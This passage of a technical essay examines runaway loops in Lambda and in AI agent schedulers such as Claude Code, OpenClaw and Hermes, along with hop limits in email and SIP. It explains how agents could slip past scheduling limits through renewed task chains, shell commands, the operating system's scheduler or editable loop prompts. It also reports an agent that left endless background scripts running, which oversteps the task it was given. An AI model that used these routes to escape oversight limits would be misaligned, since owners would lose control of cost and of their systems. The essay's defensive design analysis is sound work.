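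Lambda also can't detect a loop if the function uses an SDK that is too old. AWS lists a minimum SDK version for each programming language, such as version 1.24.46 of boto3, the SDK for Python. The Go SDK began copying the header on April 24, 2023, less than three months before loop detection launched, so programs built with earlier versions do not copy it. Lambda supplies an SDK for some languages, including Python and Node.js, but it may be older than the minimum, in which case the developer has to add a newer one. A function that nobody has updated for years may therefore lack protection, and perhaps nobody checks its bill either.

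In all these cases, the RecursiveInvocationsDropped metric gives no warning because Lambda hasn't dropped any invocations. AWS recommends separate alarms for unusual numbers of invocations and for high bills.

### A false alarm and the opt-out

One customer had intentionally built a loop to collect data from an outside service that returned results one page at a time, each with a marker for the next page. A function called Main fetched a page and sent the marker to the queue of a second function, Next, which fetched the following page and sent its marker back to Main's queue. The loop was supposed to end when the service returned no more markers, but the customer complained that after AWS introduced loop detection, it stopped after the sixteenth run.

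Although the customer objected, correctly, that neither function wrote to its own queue, Main still caused its own next run through Next. AWS's documentation introduces the problem as a function that writes to the resource that triggers it, but a revisit counter also counts repeat runs that a function causes through one or more other functions.

Lambda could not determine from the header alone that the chain would end. The alarm was false, but the customer's design relied on the outside service to end the chain. If a fault had made that service return the same marker repeatedly, the two functions would have continued indefinitely.

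The customer had installed an identical copy of the system in AWS's Ohio region, where the count rose well past 16 and the functions kept running. Ohio was on the list of regions where detection launched, and the customer had not asked AWS to turn it off there. Nobody explained the difference. If the report is accurate, Lambda can count correctly and still fail to stop a loop.

At that time, the remedy was to ask AWS Support to turn detection off for the whole account. The customer found this tedious, and it would also have removed protection from every function that was not supposed to loop. Since August 2024, owners have been able to change a single function's setting from Terminate to Allow and leave the rest protected. Here, both Main and Next would presumably need the change, because Lambda counts the returns to each.

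AWS does not report in its announcements how many loops the feature has stopped or how many of those loops were intentional. The S3 test shows that the feature can work as described, and the complaint shows that it can interrupt useful work, but they don't show how often either happens.

Owners can't adjust the threshold, so one who expects 40 pages must either accept a stop at about 16 or remove the limit by choosing Allow. Choosing Allow also ends the RecursiveInvocationsDropped count for that function. AWS advises customers to avoid such loops where they can and to add their own safeguards where they can't. In the page-by-page system, each message could carry a page number, and the functions could stop after page 50 even if the outside service supplied another marker.

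## Whether a chain can be followed when an agent writes its own next job

Lambda can stop a loop because each message carries a count of the runs that led to it. A similar record, or lineage, could in principle be attached to an agent's follow-up jobs. An agent can't wake itself, so some program has to hold the job until it is due and then start the run. That program could record which run created the job, add one to that run's count, and refuse the job once the count passed a limit.

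The plan depends on three conditions:

- Every follow-up job goes through a channel that the platform controls.
- The platform stamps each new job with its parent, the run that created it.
- If the limit applies to repeats, the platform can recognise two jobs as the same.

Lambda meets these conditions for the services it supports because AWS runs the queues, the AWS library copies the header, and each function has a fixed identity. Current agent software has trouble with all three conditions, although the missing parent stamp looks like the easiest problem to fix.

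### Claude Code's scheduled tasks

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works in sessions, which are continuing conversations that a user usually opens in a terminal. Its `/loop` command repeats a prompt at a chosen interval, such as every five minutes. The user can also ask in ordinary language for a reminder or a repeated check. The model creates such tasks with a tool called CronCreate, named after cron, the traditional Unix scheduler.

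If the user gives no interval, the model picks a delay of between one minute and one hour after each run. It waits briefly while a build is finishing and longer when nothing is pending. If the user gives no prompt either, Claude Code supplies one that tells the model to continue unfinished work, look after the current pull request (a proposed change to the code) and, when nothing else is pending, do cleanup such as hunting for bugs. Most code has something left to clean up, so the loop has no obvious end.

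Anthropic limits a Claude Code session to 50 scheduled tasks at once. A recurring task expires seven days after its creation, when it runs one last time and deletes itself. Tasks run only while Claude Code is open and idle, and if a task comes due several times during a long piece of work, it runs only once afterwards. If a loop sets its own delays and a run finishes without scheduling the next one or stopping the loop, Claude Code starts one more run about 20 minutes later. It ends the loop if that run schedules nothing. A task with a fixed interval has no such safeguard and continues until it expires or someone cancels it.

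The shortest interval is one minute, so the most that one recurring task can run before it expires is about

7 days × 24 hours × 60 minutes = 10,080 runs

A loop that runs every minute for a week would cost $10,080 at a dollar a run. If the agent always chose the longest delay, an hour, it would make 168 runs in the same week. Fifty one-minute tasks would fall due 504,000 times, but a session handles one prompt at a time. If each run took two minutes, the session could complete only about 5,040 runs a week, however many tasks it held.

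A single task expires after seven days, but a chain of tasks can last longer. Anthropic advises users who need a task to last longer to cancel it and create it again before it expires, and the model has the tools to do both. If the model replaces a task on the sixth day, the new task gets a new eight-character ID and another seven days. Anthropic doesn't describe any field that counts these renewals.

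A chain of one-time tasks would avoid the expiry, which applies only to recurring tasks. A one-time task deletes itself after it runs, so if each run created the next task, the session would stay far below its limit of 50. At one run a minute, the chain would reach 43,200 runs in 30 days. Anthropic mentions no rule against creating tasks during a scheduled run. Closing the session would end the chain, but a user can move a session to the background, where its loops keep running without a terminal.

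Claude Code shows the user each task's ID, its schedule and the time of its next run. Anthropic does not describe a record of which run created a task. The user knows which session a task belongs to, but a whole chain can run within one session.

### OpenClaw's stored jobs

OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, stores jobs separately from conversations. According to OpenClaw's *How automations work*, a program called the Gateway starts the runs and saves the jobs in a database, so a restart doesn't clear them. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* warns that deleting the conversation that created a job doesn't delete the job either. A job can start at a set time, at a fixed interval or by a calendar rule. It can also start when a command finishes or when a long-running program prints a line of output.

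OpenClaw does not appear to give recurring jobs an expiry date. It normally runs up to eight jobs at once, or 16 if enough memory is free, and it stops an isolated run (one that starts with a fresh conversation) after an hour unless the owner sets another limit. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes, a recurring job also switches itself off after ten failures in a row. These limits suit jobs that hang or fail, but a chain of short, successful runs would stay within all of them.

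OpenClaw keeps more information than Claude Code about where a job came from. It records the job's creator and owner, and can link the job to a conversation. When an agent creates a job, the job appears under the name of the person who started the session, so an administrator can see whose it is. But if each job creates the next in a chain of ten, all ten presumably carry the same person's name. OpenClaw describes no field for the run that created a job or for the number of runs before it.

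OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* explains that a job made by an agent can use only the tools available to the agent when it created the job, and that the agent cannot add tools later. The Gateway therefore already copies information about the creating run into the new job. It could also give the new job a count one higher than its parent's.

The Gateway would have to store that number when the agent creates the job. A timed run does not inherit the state of the conversation that requested it, so a count attached only to the request, like the header on a Lambda message, would be lost before the job ran.

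Storing only the parent's ID would not be enough, because the parent may no longer exist. One-time jobs normally delete themselves once they succeed. OpenClaw keeps the history of finished runs for seven days and at most the newest 2,000 records for each job, so a job that runs every minute starts losing its oldest records after about 33 hours. If each job in a chain scheduled the next one eight days ahead, the parent's history would be gone when the child ran, and nobody could trace the chain backwards, but a count stored in the child would still be available.

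Hermes Agent, a similar program from the AI company Nous Research, keeps its jobs in an ordinary file. The sample record in the company's *Cron Internals* includes the job's name, prompt, schedule, creation time and number of completed runs, but does not identify a parent job. The run count covers only that job, so a replacement would start again from zero.

### Work that never reaches the scheduler

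Even a perfect parent stamp would miss an agent that arranges its next run somewhere else. The fourth case study in *Agents of Chaos* tested this more or less by accident. In February 2026, a researcher who did not own the agents tried four times to draw them into endless loops. Each agent had its own virtual machine and unrestricted use of the shell, the command line that lets a program do almost anything on a computer.

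In the first attempt, the researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.

The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of its latest check into a file and to monitor that same file for staleness, so that each check would change the file being checked. Ash started two endless shell scripts in the background, one to monitor the file and one to update it, then reported that the setup was complete and did not loop itself. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten files, Ash listed wasted resources and the difficulty of stopping the scripts later as problems. It left both scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

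A parent stamp in OpenClaw's scheduler would not have recorded either script, because Ash created them without the scheduler. As described, the scripts used computer time but did not call the model again, so they were probably cheap. But a shell can also start expensive work. OpenClaw's documentation explains how to launch its agent from the operating system's own scheduler, and an agent with enough access could add an entry there itself. Those runs would have no job in OpenClaw's database where a count could be stored.

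For the third attempt, Ash contacted another agent, Flux, on the chat service Discord to compare notes. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare the two. It ended the exchange after about six minutes. With a stamp on each message, the harness could have recognised Flux's own output and withheld it.

Finally, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with some thoughts and a follow-up question. The agents talked for about an hour on February 8 and designed a protocol for coordinating their work. They then stopped the scheduled jobs that relayed their messages. Flux had also created a job that would check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, and it is unclear from the paper whether it was among the jobs they stopped.

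### The correction from nine days to one hour

*Agents of Chaos* originally reported that the two agents had talked for at least nine days, used about 60,000 tokens, and continued until the owner stepped in. The current text says that they talked for about an hour and stopped their own relay jobs, and it omits the token count. The researchers have been collecting corrections by checking the paper against its chat and session logs, which is probably how they found this one.

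The original figures were already hard to reconcile. Spread over nine days, 60,000 tokens is about 280 an hour, and two agents that reread their conversation before every reply would use far more.

The correction shortens the exchange, which weakens the case as evidence of a long runaway. It also changes who ended the exchange, which matters more for the design of safeguards. In the corrected account, the agents stopped on their own, whereas an owner's intervention would have shown that they needed outside help. They still had no effective limit, because only their own decision ended the exchange. The correction does not affect the two endless scripts or the open-ended polling job.

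Such an exchange might also last longer than an hour with a working scheduler. Scheduled jobs in the experiment often failed to run until an OpenClaw upgrade on February 10, two days after the relay test, and the researchers don't report repeating the test after the upgrade.

Lineage can also help identify a false alarm. Before the four planned attempts, the researchers saw agents repeatedly replying to each other, and the owner hurriedly shut down Flux. The researchers later found that a person had been prompting the agents every few messages. A record of what started each turn would have shown this before the owner acted.

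### Bringing outside work back into the count

A platform can follow some of the work that an agent starts through the shell. On most operating systems, a program passes a set of named values, called environment variables, to the programs it starts. A harness could include the chain's count in these values, and a script that launched another agent would then pass the count along. This method fails if the script clears the values or if the agent hands the job to the operating system's scheduler, which starts it later with fresh values.

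An OpenClaw agent can set up a watcher, which runs a program continuously and wakes the agent when certain output appears. On Linux, OpenClaw already tracks every process that the program starts, including those that try to detach themselves, but only if the watcher was created through the scheduler. OpenClaw's *Automation schedules* warns that switching off a watcher leaves ordinary background processes running, and someone has to find and end those separately.

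A command that is still running after an isolated run ends is less able to trigger another run. When the command finishes, OpenClaw does not wake the agent, and the Gateway rejects any further turn in the completed run's conversation. The chain would continue only if the command itself started a new run.

A stricter platform could send all model calls through one program that refuses any call without a valid count, and keep the provider's key out of the agent's reach. An endless script like Ash's would still run, but it could not use the model without being counted. This would cover most of the cost of an agent chain, but not rented servers like those in the DN42 case.

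### What counts as the same job

Even if every follow-up job passes through the scheduler and carries a reliable stamp, a revisit counter like Lambda's needs a way to identify what the chain is revisiting. Lambda can distinguish one function from another, but an agent's jobs all start the same harness. If the platform counts returns to the harness, every run in the chain adds one, so the counter just measures the chain's depth.

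To count returns to the same job, the platform would have to tell jobs apart by something other than the program they run. It could compare their prompts, but the model writes those and may word the same task differently each time. For example, an agent waiting for a broken login test to pass might write "Check whether the login test passes" for its first job, "See if sign-in is fixed yet" for its second and "Review the state of the authentication tests" for its third. A person would recognise these as the same task, but a program that compared the text would count three jobs, each on its first run.

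Other tests of sameness have their own errors, as these invented examples show:

| Test | Repeats that it misses | Different jobs that it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Job ID | A job that the agent deletes and creates again | Old and new instructions under one ID |
| Job name | A job with a new name | Two projects that each have a "Daily check" |
| Exact prompt | Any rewording, even a changed date | The same words applied to two projects |
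| Similar meaning | One task described in very different terms | Separate checks of build 41 and build 42 |

A job's ID can stay the same while its work changes. In *Agents of Chaos*, OpenClaw woke each agent every 30 minutes by default, with an instruction to follow a checklist in a file the agent could edit. An agent could therefore arrange future work by adding a task to the checklist, without creating a new job. OpenClaw has since moved these checklists into its database. Anthropic still lets users replace Claude Code's built-in loop prompt with a file, and changes to the file take effect at the next run. An agent with permission to edit that file could presumably redirect its own loop.

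A language model could judge whether two prompts mean the same thing, and OpenClaw relies on that judgement for a convenience feature. If a user asks for similar work several times, the agent may offer to schedule it. OpenClaw states that "there is no repetition-detection engine" behind the offer (its detector for repeated tool calls is a separate feature). The model detects the repetition from the conversation and checks the existing jobs to avoid a duplicate. The job list gives names and schedules but not prompts, so the model has to open a job to see what it does.

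Mistakes in that feature are fairly harmless, because the user confirms each new schedule before the agent creates it. The feature would be much weaker as a safeguard against runaway loops, because the model that schedules another check would also decide whether the check was a repeat, so the limit would again depend on the model.

Another OpenClaw feature uses an exact comparison. When a job's decision depends only on one number, such as how full a disk is, OpenClaw may offer to replace the agent with a short script. It makes the offer only if the recorded runs used the same command and followed a consistent rule. Any edit to the instructions or tools restarts the comparison. That caution makes sense here because, at worst, a missed match means the owner keeps paying for an agent. If a counter for stopping runaway loops used the same rule, the model could reset it by changing one word of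 the instructions.

A fixed label works better if someone other than the model assigns it. Programs that manage OpenClaw jobs can identify a job by a declaration key, and declaring a stopped job again in the ordinary way leaves it stopped. An owner could similarly assign one key to a whole project and require every follow-up job to inherit it. The platform could then count all the runs under that key without comparing their prompts. But the count wouldn't show whether the agent was repeating itself, so fifty different steps in a long project would count toward the limit the same as fifty identical steps in a loop.

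### Forbidding scheduled runs from creating jobs

A platform can avoid both counting and comparing by not letting one automatic run start another. GitHub has such a rule in Actions, its service that runs programs called workflows when something happens in a code repository. GitHub gives each run a temporary token, and changes made with that token generally don't start new runs. A workflow that tidies new code and saves the result therefore doesn't trigger itself. GitHub makes exceptions for events that exist specifically to start a workflow, and developers can get around the rule by giving the workflow a different credential.

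Hermes Agent has a similar rule for scheduled jobs. According to Nous Research's *Scheduled Tasks (Cron)*, an agent started by the scheduler cannot use the tool for creating, editing and removing jobs, a restriction meant to prevent "runaway scheduling loops". A user can create a job in a conversation, but that job can't create another. The harness only has to check whether the scheduler started the current run, so it doesn't need a parent's ID, a count or a test of sameness.

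The ban stops chains of new jobs but does not limit how many times an existing job repeats. If a user asks Hermes to check a website every minute and forgets about it, the job will keep running. Hermes lets users set a limit on repeats, but the limit in its sample record is blank.

The ban may also be easier to avoid than Nous Research suggests. Scheduled runs can use a terminal, and Hermes has a terminal command for creating jobs. A run might also be able to edit the job file, which is on the same computer. Nous Research describes removing the scheduling tool but doesn't mention blocking either route. A careful owner would test whether a scheduled run can create a job through the terminal before relying on the ban.

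*System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect that capable models could find such a route. In tests of several models on 100 programming and terminal tasks, a harness whose only working tool was a shell achieved accuracy similar to that of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, because the models wrote scripts in place of the missing tools. This suggests that removing one tool makes little difference to what a model can do if it keeps the shell, although the experiment did not test scheduling or whether models would evade a ban.

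A scheduled run may also reach the scheduler through another conversation. Nous Research lets a job deliver its result to Bot Chat, a local conversation where an agent responds to messages. The message, not the scheduler, starts that agent's turn. If the agent has the usual chat tools, it could create a new job that eventually sends another message to Bot Chat. To prevent this, the harness would have to attach the ban to the message, so it would again need to track lineage.

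### What a ban prevents an agent from doing

Nous Research lets owners lift the ban with a setting called `allow_agent_scheduling`. According to the setting's description, a scheduled agent without it can't arrange a one-time follow-up to something it has found, adjust how often it runs, or act as a "cron librarian" that reviews all the jobs, updates some and removes others. Even a job meant to watch for one event, report it and then delete itself needs the setting.

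Banning agents from creating follow-up jobs can increase the number of runs. Suppose a scheduled agent learns that a parcel will arrive in two days. If allowed to create a follow-up job, it could check once at the expected time. Otherwise, the owner might schedule a check every hour, 48 runs in all. At a dollar a run, the hourly checks would cost $47 more.

The effect of a ban also depends on the agent's work. A ban would have changed little for the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, which rarely scheduled anything on their own, but Jin and colleagues' agents had to manage their own waking times to do their task.

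When an owner lifts the ban, Hermes puts the jobs that scheduled agents create in the same list as all the others, with "no special ownership", and the user can edit or remove them as usual. If a new job is supposed to report back to where it came from, Hermes looks up the creating job's delivery address and copies it. It could save the creating job's ID, or its count plus one, at the same time. Because it doesn't, the owner must either ban chains or allow them without a way to trace them. Nous Research recommends, but does not require, prompts that update existing jobs instead of creating new ones each time.

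OpenClaw's permissions are more moderate. What it calls a narrow self-cleanup grant lets an isolated run inspect and remove its own job but no other. An agent running a recurring job can also choose when the job runs next, within a preset minimum and maximum delay. If it asks to return in one minute and the minimum is 15, it has to wait 15. The job keeps its ID throughout, so a platform could count its runs and its owner could switch it off in one place. OpenClaw does not state whether every other kind of scheduled run is also barred from creating new jobs.

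Those permissions would let an agent slow down, speed up within limits and stop when its work was finished. They would not let it schedule the parcel check, which has a different purpose. The platform could ask a person to approve that job. Hermes can keep a new job paused until its operator approves it. OpenClaw's developers prefer to ask before creating the job and then create it switched on. They argue that a failing job at least reports its errors, whereas nobody notices a paused job that is waiting for an answer.

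Neither arrangement helps much when a scheduled agent finds something at three in the morning that needs another look at five. The platform must either delay the follow-up until someone is awake to approve it or allow a certain number of jobs without approval.

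## Depth counters and the problem of branching

A platform that lets agents create some jobs without approval could limit the length of each chain with a depth counter, which counts the steps since the starting event. Each job needs a reliable stamp identifying its parent, but the counter doesn't compare jobs, so a model cannot get around it by rewording a prompt.

### Hop limits on packets and email

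Computer networks have used depth counters for decades. Every packet on the internet carries a number in its time-to-live field. Each router that passes the packet on lowers the number by at least one. A router that finds the number at zero discards the packet, notifies the sender and returns the beginning of the discarded packet. As Lawrence, Hawrylyshen and Sparks explain in *Problems with Max-Forwards Processing (and Potential Solutions)* (2005), the number originally meant the seconds a packet could spend in the network, but in practice it became a count of steps, or hops.

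In email, the hop count goes up, because each mail server adds a line called a Received field to the message. Most servers refuse a message that has too many of these fields. In *Tools in the war on mail loops*, Bernstein (1997) reports that some legitimate messages take as many as 20 hops. He says the mail program sendmail typically refuses messages with more than 25 Received fields, while his own program, qmail, allows 100. Cisco names the removal of Received fields as a common cause of runaway mail loops, presumably because the count then starts again.

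A depth limit of *d* keeps every path from the starting event to at most *d* steps, even if every step goes somewhere new, but it does not limit the number of paths.

Bernstein illustrates the problem with a user who has three email accounts and wants every message delivered to all three. The user sets each account to forward to the other two. Every message becomes two at each hop, so with a limit of 50 hops, someone who writes to one account receives 2^50 bounce messages, or about 1.1 quadrillion. The limit makes the loop finite, but no mail system could handle that many messages. Bernstein therefore calls hop counting a "weapon of last resort".

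Bernstein's main defence in qmail is closer to a revisit counter. Each forwarding account adds its address to the message and refuses any message that already contains that address. If two of the three accounts do this, the message bounces only a few times.

### How many runs fit under a depth limit

Suppose each run causes *b* new runs and the tree has *d* generations, with the first run as generation one. The total number of runs is

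1 + b + b² + … + b^(d − 1) = (b^d − 1) / (b − 1)

With a fan-out of one, the sum is *d*, and the right-hand side doesn't apply because it would divide by zero. The table gives the totals for 16 generations. One cost column uses Lambda's charge for a short run, about 41 cents per million runs, and the other uses the 28 cents per run from the hypothetical overnight bill.

| Fan-out | Runs in 16 generations | Cost at Lambda's charge | Cost at 28 cents a run |
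|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | Under a cent | $4.48 |
| 2 | 65,535 | 3 cents | $18,350 |
| 3 | 21,523,360 | $8.79 | $6.0 million |

Lambda stops a loop after about 16 runs. In AWS's published design, each message carries its own count, which implies that every branch can reach 16 and that these totals apply to Lambda. This is inferred from the design, not measured. If the inference is right, the thumbnail function that saves three sizes of each image to its own folder could run 21.5 million times after one upload. With 1,000 copies running at once and each run taking a tenth of a second, that would take about 36 minutes.

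Two-thirds of those runs are in the last generation, so lowering the limit from 16 to 15 would prevent about 14 million of them. An alarm on refused runs would be much less useful, because if Lambda handled the events roughly in the order they arrived, it would not refuse any until nearly all 21.5 million runs had happened.

### Internet telephony's limit of 70 hops

The Session Initiation Protocol (SIP), a standard for setting up calls over the internet, relied on a depth counter that its engineers later had to repair. A caller's phone sends a request to a proxy server, which passes it towards the other person. If that person has several devices, the proxy can fork the request by sending a copy to each, so that a desk phone and a mobile ring together.

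The 1999 version of the standard included a check for loops, but the check had a serious bug. It also rejected spirals, in which a request returns to a proxy with a new destination. A spiral can be legitimate, for example when a call to an employee is redirected to a colleague and comes back to the company's proxy.

*SIP*, Rosenberg's revised standard of 2002, made a hop limit compulsory and loop detection optional. Each request now carried a number called Max-Forwards, normally 70, and each proxy subtracted one before passing the request on. If a request ran out of hops, the proxy returned the error "Too Many Hops". Rosenberg explains that 70 was meant to be high enough that only looping requests would be dropped, and low enough that a loop would not use up the proxies' resources.

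That reasoning works if each proxy forwards a request to one place. In October 2005, Lawrence and colleagues described an attack using proxies that fork, or forward a request to several places. The attacker opens two accounts on each of two proxies and sets every account to forward to both accounts on the other proxy. One call request becomes two, then four, then eight, doubling until the hops run out. The attack requires the attacker to send fewer than ten messages.

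The attacker may need only one account. They register two forwarding addresses that both lead back to it and differ only in a meaningless label. The proxy stores them as different addresses but ignores the labels when it looks up the account, so every request forks into two copies that return to the same account.

Lawrence and colleagues put the number of requests at about 2^70. *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies* (Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008), the standard that repaired the fault, gives 2^71 − 1, or about 2.4 sextillion. The tree formula also gives 2^71 − 1, because the original request and 70 rounds of forwarding make 71 generations. The last generation contains 2^70 requests.

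Developers had already tried a version of the attack at SIPit 17, an event for testing SIP products together. Six proxies forwarded requests to one another. Two dropped out within minutes, and two others occasionally shut down, restarted and resumed forwarding requests. Every proxy limited Max-Forwards to 20, a number the developers had apparently all settled on without a written rule.

After several hours, Lawrence and colleagues estimated that the test would take just under ten days to finish. They calculated that it would take three trillion years with a limit of 70. That second figure looks ten times too low, because even at a fan-out of two, 50 more hops multiply the work by 2^50, which turns ten days into about 30 trillion years. Three trillion years would fit a system that finished the original test in one day, a case they also discuss. Whichever figure is right, the hop limit would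 not have ended the flood before the proxies failed.

### Loop detection returns

Sparks and colleagues made loop detection compulsory again for any proxy that forks a request, and corrected the method. The proxy adds to each copy a code computed from everything that affects where the request goes next. If the request comes back, the proxy computes the code again. If the codes match, the request has looped and the proxy rejects it. If the code has changed, the request is in a spiral and can continue.

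This reduces the four-account attack from 2^71 − 1 requests to 14. The proxies forward 2 requests, then 4, 4 and 4 more, by which point every path has returned to an account it has already visited.

More accounts weaken this protection. Suppose an attacker has ten accounts and sets each to forward to all ten. Even if every proxy detects loops, a path can visit the accounts in any order before it repeats one, and there are so many orders that the proxies forward 9,864,100 requests. By the same arithmetic, an eleventh account would raise the total to about 108.5 million.

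A branching process could probably get around Lambda's revisit counter in the same way, because functions that each trigger several others can create an enormous number of paths that each stay within the limit.

### Dividing an allowance among branches

To limit attacks that use many accounts, Sparks and colleagues added a second number, Max-Breadth, which caps how many branches of a request can be active at once and is normally 60. A proxy that forwards a request to two places at the same time might give each copy 30, and the next proxies must divide those shares further. A proxy that receives a breadth of one can still try several destinations, but only one at a time.

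When a branch finishes, its share becomes available again. A proxy with eight phones to try and a breadth of four can ring four, then try another each time one fails. Because of this reuse, Max-Breadth spreads an attack's traffic over a longer period without reducing the total. Sparks and colleagues expect operators to use that time to find and disable the accounts responsible.

They also considered forbidding reuse. A request with a breadth of 60 could then have caused at most 60 transactions. They rejected the idea because it would have drastically changed how far requests could travel and would probably have broken existing systems.

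Lawrence and colleagues had earlier proposed dividing the hops themselves among the copies of a forked request. If a request with 70 hops left forked in two, each copy would get about half. All the copies together could not make more than 70 hops, but the request would get only about six hops deep if every proxy forked it in two, and about three if every proxy forked it in three. Usually only one or two proxies on a route fork a request. For such routes, Lawrence and colleagues estimated a reach of 17 hops with two branches at each fork and seven with three.

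Both rejected designs use a conserved budget, which a run must divide among the runs it causes. The same method could apply to an agent's money or tokens. For telephone calls, the engineers chose to preserve reach, accepting that they could not limit the total.

All of these limits also require the request to keep its record. Sparks and colleagues warn that a call can lose its history when it passes from SIP into the ordinary telephone network and back. Neither the hop limit nor loop detection can then stop a loop, and Max-Breadth cannot slow it down. The same can happen to an agent's chain if it passes through an outside scheduler that drops the count.

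### Layers of subagents

Several agent programs limit both depth and how many subagents can run at once. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, Claude Code by default allows three layers of subagents below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once. A subagent in the third layer generally does not receive the tool for starting others, so it has to do the work itself. Users can change both limits. Anthropic sets no limit on the total number of subagents in a session.

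If the main agent and every subagent above the last layer each start 20 subagents, the three layers contain

20 + 20² + 20³ = 8,420 subagents

Suppose each works for five minutes and costs a dollar. If they could all run at once, the three layers would take about 15 minutes. With only 20 running at a time, they would take at least 35 hours. The bill is $8,420 either way, but the limit holds spending to $240 an hour, so the owner has more than a day to notice.

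Claude Code may start fewer than 8,420 subagents because it allows only 20 to run at once. It rejects any more instead of queuing them, and the error message instructs the model not to retry. A subagent normally waits for the ones it has started and presumably still counts toward the limit while it waits. If the main agent started 20 at once, they would reach the limit and could not start any of their own. But the model can start more once some have finished, so the total is reduced only if the model does not retry.

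The limit of 20 also has exceptions. Anthropic does not check it when Claude resumes a finished subagent or enforce it in sessions that use the ultracode setting. Some features have separate limits. Soldani (2026) reports in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* that one run can delegate to at most a thousand copies.

Other systems set different depth limits and count depth differently. *AgentSpawn* (Costa, 2026), a system for writing code, sets a maximum depth of three but includes the original agent, which leaves two layers of subagents. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* allows five by default. The table shows how many subagents those layers could hold if every agent that can start subagents started five or 20 over its lifetime.

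| System | Layers of subagents | Limit at one time | Total with 5 each | Total with 20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpawn | 2 | 4 | 30 | 420 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 20 in the session | 155 | 8,420 |
| OpenClaw | 5 | 5 active for each agent | 3,905 | 3,368,420 |

OpenClaw limits each agent to five active subagents, so the total number running could grow with each layer of subagents. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists separate settings in Codex, the company's coding program, for how deeply agents can be nested and how many can run at once.

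A low limit on fan-out would prevent most of these trees, but it would also prevent useful work. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, 2026) describes an agent that writes a script to start subagents in parallel. The default depth limit is three, and the size of the task determines the number of subagents. One document in the paper's benchmark has 1,772 entries, and the agent can give each its own subagent.

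This breadth seems to help. With the same model, their system scored 81.36% on questions about long documents, compared with 71.75% for an ordinary coding agent. However, its subagents can start others, and if each of those 1,772 started another 1,772, the next layer would contain about 3.1 million. Lumer and Paul report nothing like this, but a limit of three layers would not prevent it.

Costa argues that the coordination needed for more than three levels may outweigh the gains, and considers adapting the limit to the task an open problem. A better depth limit would still not cap the number of subagents at each level.

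### Useful long chains and harmful short ones

Follow-up jobs raise a different problem, because even a chain that never branches can be long for good reasons. If an agent checks a website every hour and each run schedules the next, a depth limit of 16 would end the monitoring after 16 hours. The owner could raise the limit to 8,760, enough for a year of hourly checks, but a faulty chain that ran once a minute could then continue for six days and cost $8,760 at a dollar a run.

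The depth count also depends on how the agent arranges the work. If it creates one recurring job instead of a chain of single jobs, the schedule starts every run, so the depth never rises. A depth counter would stop the chain after 16 hours but let the recurring job run indefinitely, even though both do the same checks at the same cost.

A run can be harmful without triggering another. The database command in Cloudflare's D1 that rewrote a whole table for every request caused its damage at depth one. The DN42 agent's bill came mainly from the servers it built, not from follow-up jobs. A depth limit of two would not have prevented either bill.

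In telephony, a long path is good evidence of a fault. Lawrence and colleagues write that when a request reached the hop limit, the cause was usually incorrect routing, often a loop, and rarely a destination that was too far away. A call has a destination, and a working route to it is much shorter than 70 hops.

A high count is weaker evidence of a loop in email, since some legitimate messages come close to sendmail's usual limit of 25. In *More intelligent mail loop detection* (Youngman, 2007), Youngman, a mail administrator, describes messages that another organisation's server had stamped repeatedly. They had already escaped the loop when they arrived, but his server rejected them because they carried too many stamps. An hourly monitor has no destination, so the length of its chain of runs doesn't show whether it should continue.

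A wrongly stopped monitor may also do harm unnoticed, because its owner may believe it is still watching the website. Lawrence and colleagues complained that SIP's "too many hops" error often did not show which proxy had rejected the request or how the request had reached it. They proposed returning the rejected request's headers to the sender. A scheduler that refused a follow-up job could likewise send the owner the job's instructions and a list of the runs that led to it.

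### Resetting the count

When a chain reaches its depth limit, the platform could pause it instead of ending it permanently, ask the owner whether to continue, and reset the count to one if the owner agrees.

With a limit of 16, the owner of an hourly monitor would receive about 548 approval requests a year and would probably start approving them without reading them. A limit of 168 would mean one request a week. If the chain never branched and each run cost a dollar, the owner could lose at most $168 between approvals, which seems reasonable for one hourly job. A job that ran every minute would reach the same limit in under three hours, so the limit would have to depend on how often the job runs.

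Renewal would not work for a tree if each branch separately asked the owner for permission to continue. If each run starts two more, the sixteenth generation contains 32,768 runs, and each could send a request. The owner would need to approve the whole tree at once, but a depth counter could not show how many runs the tree contained.

Approval for a renewal must also come from a person, because otherwise two agents could keep extending each other's chains. Anthropic already has a similar rule for Claude Code's permission prompts, where a message from another agent never counts as the user's approval.

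The platform could instead count only the runs that make no progress and reset the count whenever one does. A productive project could then continue for hundreds of steps, while a stuck one would stop after 16. Bernstein uses a related rule in qmail, where each mail server must pass a message to one closer to the recipient.

An hourly monitor has no measure of progress comparable to distance from a recipient. If the website works all night, the monitor has done its job without changing anything, but a simple counter of runs that change nothing would stop it after 16 hours. The thumbnail function saves a new file on every run, so the same counter might register each file as progress and never stop it. Counting only useless runs would therefore help only if the platform had a measure of progress that worked for both cases.

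## Detecting repetition and lack of progress

A platform that cannot trace where a run came from can still monitor what the run does. Even without a parent stamp or a depth count, software could detect an agent that makes the same failed request twenty times, or one that wakes every hour and achieves nothing. But useful work also repeats, and no software can determine for every program whether it will stop.

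### The limit in principle

The halting problem is to find a procedure that always determines correctly whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. No such procedure exists, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. The usual proof starts by assuming that there is one, called the checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so it can't exist.

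This rules out only a method that works for every program. A program that counts to ten, for example, will clearly stop. Practical tools handle many such cases and make some errors on the rest. A tool that searches code for loops with no limit will flag some that would have ended anyway, and one that checks for repeated behaviour will miss a loop in which some detail always changes. A cap on the number of steps requires no prediction because it forces the program to stop, though perhaps too early.

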